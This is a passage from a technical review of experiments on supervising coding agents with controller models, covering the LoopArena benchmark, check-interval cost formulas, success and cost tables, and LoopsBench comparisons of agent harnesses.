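| B | Remove a package that the latest-version environment still uses | A working environment breaks |
| C | Keep `drf39` and inspect the configuration again | A round goes on a question that the packet has already answered |
| D | Remove `drf39` and preserve the active configurations | The last leftover goes and the rest still works |

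D is the correct answer. Wang and colleagues don't publish the results of running each option, so the consequences in the table follow from the instructions alone.

A controller that has reduced the task to "remove old packages" might choose A or B, because both remove something. Both are wrong because they don't account for what the user wanted to keep. C avoids damage but tells the worker to keep the one package that should be removed. D names the package to remove and protects the others.

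The advance and verify instructions are illustrations. A controller could turn D into the advance instruction below. It could send the verify instruction for the same repository if its report had covered only the test configuration and not the files that control automated builds.

| Field | Advance | Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove the unused `drf39` entry | Find out whether any environment or automated build still uses `drf39` |
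| Context | The quoted configuration shows no environment that uses it | The quoted configuration shows no use; nobody has checked the build files |
| Required outcomes | The entry is gone, and the test tool can still read the configuration | A list of remaining uses, or the searches that found none |
| Prohibited actions | Changing any other package | Removing `drf39` or editing the configuration |
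| Completion condition | The worker has made the edit and run one check of the configuration | The worker has searched both places |
| Protected invariants | Active environments keep their packages | The configuration stays as it is |
| Acceptance evidence | The recorded changes show only this removal, and the check reports no error | The search results cover both places and support the answer |

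The worker can complete the verify instruction whether or not it finds remaining uses, whereas the advance instruction requires the entry to be gone. If the verify instruction required "no remaining uses" as acceptance evidence, the worker could satisfy it with a careless search that missed some.

For a verify assignment, the harness adds an instruction not to drift into unrelated implementation work. The worker must cover the relevant boundary cases named in the task and must not generalise from one success. It must also observe every relevant kind of output, such as error messages and exit status.

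### How long an assignment should be

A worker given short assignments returns control often, but each return requires a report and a decision. On LoopArena's full tasks, one report and one decision together cost about as much as 2 worker turns when Qwen3.7-Plus is the controller, and about as much as 17 when Claude Opus 4.8 is. Long assignments need fewer reports but leave more time for a mistake to do damage. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, Claude Code kept returning to an unresponsive window for more than 400 steps without collecting the remaining evidence.

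Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best interval between checks for a simplified case. An agent performs *n* steps, each with probability *ε* of an error. After every *k* steps, a perfect check costs as much as *c* steps. If the check finds an error, the agent repeats all *k* steps. The expected cost is

(*n* / *k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − *ε*)^(−*k*).

There are *n* / *k* segments, and each attempt at a segment takes *k* + *c* units of work. The last factor is the average number of attempts, since an attempt passes only if all *k* steps are correct. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is close to the square root of *c* / *ε*. A check that takes four times as much work should therefore come about half as often.

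In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra worked through 16-step arithmetic chains with an error rate of about 4.9% per step. The formula gives these expected costs, measured in steps:

| Cost of one check | Check every step | Every 4 steps | Every 8 steps | Only after 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 24 | 27 | 38 |
| 4 | 84 | 39 | 36 | 45 |
| 16 | 286 | 98 | 72 | 71 |

The measured costs were lowest at the predicted intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps. But Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply between points in a chain, so a constant rate is only an approximation.

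Suppose that one worker turn in a hundred in LoopArena introduced an error. With the costs above, the best assignment length would be about 13 turns with Qwen3.7-Plus as controller and about 34 with Claude Opus 4.8. Their assignments actually averaged 23 and 27 turns. This comparison is rough, because nobody has measured the worker's error rate per turn, LoopArena's reports are not perfect checks, and its harness doesn't discard faulty work. Still, a developer with an expensive controller has a reason to give longer assignments.

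A capable model can also handle large assignments well. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. It got the final answer right in 65 chains when it solved each chain in a single call, and in all 70 when it worked step by step with a check. The single call used about 1,300 input tokens per chain, and the step-by-step method used about 3,200.

More frequent checks brought a small gain in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which tested agents that operate computers and websites. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, the success rate was 21.7% without a verifier, 23.4% with a check at the end and 24.3% with a check every five steps. On website tasks, the rates were 45.0%, 46.1% and 46.9%. Early checks should matter most when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

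The timing of checks may matter more than their number. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every three, five or seven steps with checks triggered by events in the run. Even the best fixed interval cost substantially more per task than event-triggered checks on both benchmarks, and it was notably less accurate on website tasks. LoopArena's completion condition is a kind of event, since control returns when a piece of work is done rather than after a set number of turns.

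However, LoopArena relies on the worker to recognise that event. Its turn and time limits apply to the whole run, so a stuck worker could use up most of the budget in one assignment. *ScopeAct* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, uses a similar "Delegation Contract" that specifies a subgoal and the conditions for returning control. However, a program checks progress before accepting a claim of completion, and it can also interrupt the work.

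The right length for an assignment also depends on the work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a prompt for coding agents which recommends that the main agent delegate only the concrete output it needs next and keep tightly connected work to itself. *Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that use large bundles of operations and switch to single operations to recover from a failure. A controller could similarly give long assignments while work goes well and shorter ones after a failed check.

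LoopArena can't show whether this would help, because its controllers choose where each assignment ends and their average rounds differ little in length. A direct test would run the same controller and worker on the same tasks with different limits on turns per assignment, say 10, 25 and 50.

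## How well supervised loops perform

A supervisory layer adds reports, decisions and extra rounds of work to every run, so it is worth using only if it increases the number of completed tasks. LoopArena is the most direct published test of this, because it keeps the worker the same and changes only the guidance. In the main experiments, Qwen3.7-Plus is both worker and reporter, and the controller is one of six models.

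### Choices, slices and full tasks

The cheapest of LoopArena's three tests has 160 questions like the one about the unused `drf39` package. Each controller answers every question once, choosing which of four Loop Contracts is best.

Wang and colleagues found the right answers by experiment. They picked a random control cycle in a recorded run, kept the contract the original controller had written there, and obtained three plausible alternatives. They then restored the repository to that point and carried out all four contracts twice, with a different random seed each time. After the first assignment, the same controller guided all four runs to their end. The winner was the contract that led to a passing solution or, if several did, the one that needed the fewest further control cycles, with ties broken by the fewest worker turns. The question entered the benchmark only if the same contract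 won both times.

This procedure tests the results of a decision, but it may let in some arbitrary answers. If all four contracts are equally good and always lead to a passing solution, small random differences in length determine the winner, and the same contract wins both sets of runs a quarter of the time. If half of the candidate questions were like this and the other half had a reliable winner, one in five benchmark questions would have an arbitrary answer. A third set of runs would remove most of these.

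The other two tests involve real work. In a *task slice*, the worker starts in a repository where the earlier stages are finished and has to complete the next one, as in the configuration example. A full task starts from the beginning. LoopArena has 80 full tasks and one slice from each. Each controller attempts every slice and every full task three times, for 240 runs per test. A run succeeds only if the final repository passes the scored tests and the controller has kept to the required format, so nearly finished work counts as a failure.

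The tasks come from three existing benchmarks. SlopCodeBench supplies 21, which can have several checkpoints that the worker must pass in order. BeyondSWE supplies 29, which go beyond fixing a bug in one repository. The other 30 come from *LoopsBench*, a collection of long software projects that Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled.

### The scores

The table gives results for the six controllers and the two comparison conditions: no control (the worker alone) and fixed control (the same goal repeated at each pause).

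| Condition | Correct choices | Slices completed | Full tasks completed | Cost per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 49.17% | 27.50% | $2.61 |
| Fixed control | – | 55.00% | 31.25% | $9.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.88% | 56.67% | 36.25% | $34.68 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.63% | 56.67% | 34.17% | $12.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.25% | 58.75% | 33.75% | $20.63 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.13% | 55.83% | 33.75% | $11.58 |
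| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.63% | 50.83% | 28.33% | $32.66 |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.38% | 40.42% | 24.17% | $11.97 |

Four of the six controllers completed more full tasks than fixed control, a program that repeats the same message. But the six together succeeded in 457 of 1,440 runs (31.7%), almost exactly the rate for fixed control. The best controller, GPT-5.5, did 5 percentage points better than fixed control at 3.7 times the cost.

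Fixed control scored 3.75 points higher than no control. With or without fixed control, the worker solved 29 of the 80 full tasks at least once in three attempts, but it solved 20 tasks all three times with fixed control and only 14 without it. Repeating the goal seems mainly to have made the worker more consistent on tasks it could already solve, perhaps by preventing some early finishes. With GPT-5.5 as controller, the worker solved 36 tasks at least once, so GPT-5.5 also extended the range of tasks the worker could complete.

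The slices cost less to run than the full tasks, but they rank the controllers less reliably than early results suggested. On a smaller set of 27 tasks with five of the controllers, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two tests, where 1 means the same order. The counts for all 80 tasks and six controllers give 0.74. Even that correlation depends on including DeepSeek and GLM, which came fifth and sixth on both tests. Among the other four controllers, the correlation is zero. The slices can therefore identify a weak controller but can't show which of the better ones to use.

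### Where GPT-5.5 gained its lead

The totals hide large differences between the three sources of tasks.

| Condition | SlopCodeBench (63 runs) | BeyondSWE (87 runs) | LoopsBench (90 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5 | 21 | 40 |
| Fixed control | 3 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 19 | 52 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 6 | 19 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 22 | 49 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5 | 20 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 19 | 43 |
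| GLM 5.2 | 0 | 17 | 41 |

On the BeyondSWE tasks, supervision made no visible difference. The worker succeeded 21 times alone and between 17 and 22 times with a controller.

On the LoopsBench tasks, fixed control produced most of the gain, raising the number of successful runs from 40 to 53. The best controller, Qwen3.7-Plus, reached 57, and GPT-5.5 reached 52.

GPT-5.5's entire lead over fixed control comes from SlopCodeBench, where it succeeded 16 times and fixed control 3 times. On slices from the same source, GPT-5.5 succeeded 42 times and fixed control 43 times. The difference may arise because a slice begins with correct code, whereas each later checkpoint of a full task begins with whatever code the worker left behind. A full run also succeeds only if every checkpoint passes. A small fault that escapes the tests at one checkpoint can make the next one harder, and GPT-5.5 may have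 been better at getting the worker to remove such faults before moving on.

If this explanation is right, a capable controller is most useful on work that builds on its own earlier results. But the evidence is thin. Each task can contribute at most three successes, so as few as five tasks could account for the 13-run lead. The runs with GPT-5.5 as controller were also the longest, averaging 356 worker turns compared with 211 under fixed control, so some of the lead may come from the extra work rather than the controller's instructions. Longer runs don't always do better, though. With DeepSeek as controller, the worker averaged 331 turns and did worse than under fixed control.

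### How much of the lead could be chance

The 80 tasks are a small sample of the software work that someone might want to supervise, so GPT-5.5's success rate of 36.25% has a standard error of about 4.9 points across tasks. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 27% to 46%, includes the success rates for both fixed control and no control.

That interval is too wide for a comparison between two conditions, because both faced the same tasks and a very hard task lowers both rates. The variation between repeated runs on the same 80 tasks implies a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between GPT-5.5 and fixed control. GPT-5.5's lead of 5 points is two and a half times that, so it was probably the better controller on these particular tasks, although some of its lead is likely due to luck because it was the best of six controllers.

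Whether the lead would carry over to other tasks is much less certain. Estimating this requires knowing how the difference varies from task to task, but Wang and colleagues give the number of tasks that each condition solved zero, one, two or three times, not which tasks these were. Since the lead comes from only one of the three sources, someone whose work resembles the BeyondSWE tasks has little reason to expect it.

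### Choosing well and supervising well

Controllers that made more individual decisions correctly tended to complete more full tasks, but with only six controllers, the rank correlation of 0.70 could easily have arisen by chance. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus came first and second on both measures. However, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the lowest decision accuracy at 43%, completed as many full tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, which chose correctly 56% of the time. GLM chose correctly more often than Qwen3.6 but completed the fewest full tasks.

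Part of the mismatch comes from the questions. On the 67 questions drawn from LoopsBench, all six controllers got between 18 and 23 right, and guessing would get about 17. GPT-5.5 had the lowest score on these questions, although it answered 81 of the other 93 correctly. The LoopsBench questions may be very hard, or their packets may lack the information that determines the best choice. Some may also have arbitrary answers of the kind described above. Whatever the reason, they add a lot of noise to the total.

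A real run also differs because the controller has to write an assignment instead of recognising a good one, and it can correct a poor decision in a later round. A controller that often picks the second-best step may still finish the task if it notices what went wrong.

A token limit also contributed to GLM's low score. Controllers may write at most 20,480 tokens per reply, including reasoning. In the full-task runs, GLM reached this limit in 271 of 1,849 replies, or about 15%. Across slices and full tasks, 339 of its 361 cut-off replies contained reasoning but no answer. LoopArena counts this as a failure of the controller, whatever the state of the code. DeepSeek reached the limit in 19 of 2,500 full-task replies, and the other four controllers never did.

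A developer who used GLM with the same limit would have the same problem, so the score is a fair measure of the whole set-up, but it is weak evidence of GLM's judgement. A higher limit, or a harness that prompted GLM for a shorter answer after a cut-off, might raise the score considerably.

### What the extra money pays for

Wang and colleagues calculate costs from providers' list prices, without the caching discount that many providers give for recently processed text. A coding agent resends its whole conversation with each turn, so caching could make real bills much lower. The figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for planning a budget.

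The worker accounted for most of the cost of a full run, from 62% with Claude Opus 4.8 as controller to 94% with DeepSeek. A run with GPT-5.5 cost $26.42 for the worker, $6.18 for the controller and $2.08 for the reporter. The controller's own price is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of a run. DeepSeek's decisions cost only 15 cents per run, yet its runs were almost as expensive as GPT-5.5's. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most expensive controller at $7.16 per run, but its runs cost $14 less in total than GPT-5.5's.

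The worker took about as many turns with DeepSeek as with Claude Opus 4.8 (331 and 324 on average), but cost 2.4 times as much with DeepSeek, probably because more text accumulated in the conversation. Every later turn sends that text again, and the worker's price per token triples when the input exceeds 256,000 tokens, so a few very long conversations can dominate the average. A controller can influence how much text accumulates by the work it assigns, for example by requesting a narrow search instead of a full listing.

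Compared with fixed control, Qwen3.7-Plus as controller produced 7 more successes in 240 runs, at an extra cost of about $110 per additional success. GPT-5.5 produced 12 more, at about $504 each. These are rough estimates, and with so few additional successes, either could change a lot if the experiment were repeated.

A developer could also spend the money on repeated attempts. Three unsupervised runs cost $7.83 in total, and at least one of the three succeeded on 29 of the 80 tasks (36.25%). A single run with GPT-5.5 as controller had the same success rate and cost $34.68.

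The comparison favours repeated attempts because it leaves out the need to pick the successful one. LoopArena's hidden tests can identify it, but a developer without such tests would have to rely on other checks, and picking at random would bring the rate back to 27.5%. A supervised run produces one result, so no selection is needed. But if a project already has a good test suite, running an unsupervised agent several times may be a cheaper way to get the same benefit. LoopArena doesn't test an unsupervised worker with the same budget as a supervised one, so it can't show which is better.

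### What the experiment leaves open

LoopArena counts every unsuccessful run the same way, whether the controller stopped too early, the worker ran out of turns, or a reply broke the format. Two controllers with the same success rate could therefore differ greatly in how often they deliver faulty work as finished. The harness saves every stop decision, so counting these cases would need no new runs.

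The results also apply only to the complete arrangement of worker, reporter and controller. No condition gives the controller tools, pairs the worker with a different reporter model, or removes the reporter while keeping the controller. If a controller fails, the cause may be a poor decision, a report that omitted the decisive fact, or a worker that couldn't carry out a good instruction.

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with another worker. They chose 20 tasks at random and ran four controllers with DeepSeek in place of Qwen3.7-Plus as worker and reporter. Successes on full tasks fell from 92 to 70 out of 240 runs. The two Qwen controllers still ranked above DeepSeek and GLM but swapped first and second place. This is some evidence that a good controller for one worker is also good for another, although the comparison left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also had no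 unsupervised runs, so it doesn't show whether supervision helped the DeepSeek worker.

The six controllers do not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and no LoopArena scores for either seem to be public. It is hard to predict how newer models would change the results, because a stronger controller might write better assignments, while a stronger worker would make fewer mistakes for the controller to correct.

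### LoopsBench and the same model in different agents

LoopsBench, which supplied 30 of LoopArena's tasks, compares complete coding agents, some of which run the same model, rather than supervisors. Li and colleagues built its 112 tasks from university programming projects, sequences of merged pull requests, and lines of research in which later papers extend the code of earlier ones. Each task has separately testable units, from two in the smallest tasks to 817 in one drawn from the ClickHouse database.

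Some units depend on others. A type checker, for example, may need a parser. The benchmark records these dependencies and counts a unit's tests only when all the units it depends on have passed. Once a unit passes, its tests continue to apply, so the benchmark can detect a *regression*, a later edit that breaks finished work. The agent sees all the requirements and tests from the start and may work in any order, but it is not told which units the benchmark currently counts as complete.

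Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in six coding agents. They tested each agent in a single stretch of work and again with an outer loop that continued the run on the remaining work.

| Agent running GPT-5.4 | Tasks resolved in one stretch | With an outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15 (13.39%) | 21 (18.75%) |
| Claude Code | 14 (12.50%) | 20 (17.86%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 (10.71%) | 17 (15.18%) |
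| OpenHands | 7 (6.25%) | 11 (9.82%) |
| SWE-agent | 6 (5.36%) | 10 (8.93%) |
| mini-swe-agent | 5 (4.46%) | 8 (7.14%) |

The outer loop helped every agent, raising the number of resolved tasks by 40% to 67%. This agrees with LoopArena, where fixed control raised the worker's successes on LoopsBench tasks by about a third. On projects with many units, an agent evidently stops while it could still make progress, and sending it back to work is an easy way to improve results.

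Absolute success rates differ widely between the two benchmarks. The best combination in LoopsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with the outer loop, resolved 25% of the tasks. LoopArena's worker, Qwen3.7-Plus, succeeded in 44% of its runs on LoopsBench tasks without any supervision. Qwen3.7-Plus is unlikely to be that much stronger than Claude Opus 4.7, so the 30 tasks in LoopArena are probably among the easier ones in LoopsBench.

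The choice of agent also mattered. With the outer loop, GPT-5.4 resolved 21 tasks in Codex and 8 in mini-swe-agent. Most of the gap is between the three commercial agents and the three open-source ones, and agents within each group differ by only a few tasks. A one-task difference, such as that between Codex and Claude Code, is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 112.

The agents differ in their tools, their prompts and the way they manage long conversations, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. In the traces, the commercial agents' recorded plans matched the real dependencies better, with F1 scores of 0.58 to 0.71 compared with 0.27 to 0.39 for the open-source agents. The commercial agents also wrote more tests. Better planning may have led to more resolved tasks, or both may result from something else in the agents' design.

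All six agents caused regressions. The commercial agents broke between 4.8% and 7.1% of the work they had already completed, and the open-source agents broke at most 2.5%. The open-source agents had completed less work that could break, so their lower rate doesn't show that they were more careful. Because agents can break finished work, a controller has reason to obtain recent results for the early requirements, as well as for the last assignment, before it stops.

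Li and colleagues also report results for four ways of keeping an agent working. Codex's `/goal` command resolved 20.59% of tasks and Claude Code's resolved 17.65%. The Ralph loop, which starts each round with an empty conversation, resolved 7.84%. Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which divide the work among specialised agents, resolved 24.11%. These figures do not form a clean ranking, because the sets of tasks probably differed. The first three percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 102, and the last to a whole number out of 112. Codex and Claude Code also normally run different companies' models.

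### Evidence that the agent program matters less

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found smaller differences in success rates. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in the open-source agents Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between agents, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

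This does not necessarily contradict LoopsBench. All three agents were open-source, and the open-source agents in LoopsBench were also within three points of each other. With 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is four tasks, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The tasks also differed, and how an agent manages its history should matter more in a project with hundreds of units than in a self-contained exercise.

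Each agent also had its own pattern of failure, which held with both models. Goose failed mostly because of faulty reasoning, OpenHands tended to have trouble with verification or run out of turns, and OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. A supervisor could use these patterns. An agent that idles needs to be interrupted, which LoopArena's controller can't do, while one that has trouble verifying its work would benefit more from a separate check.

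Some of these interventions don't need a model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one harness on three coding benchmarks. One supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results by a fixed procedure as the conversation filled up, and responded to repeated or stalled work. The success rates differed even though the model was the same. LoopArena's fixed control is much cruder. A harness with rules for stalled work and overlong conversations would be a harder baseline for a model controller to beat, but LoopArena has not yet included one.
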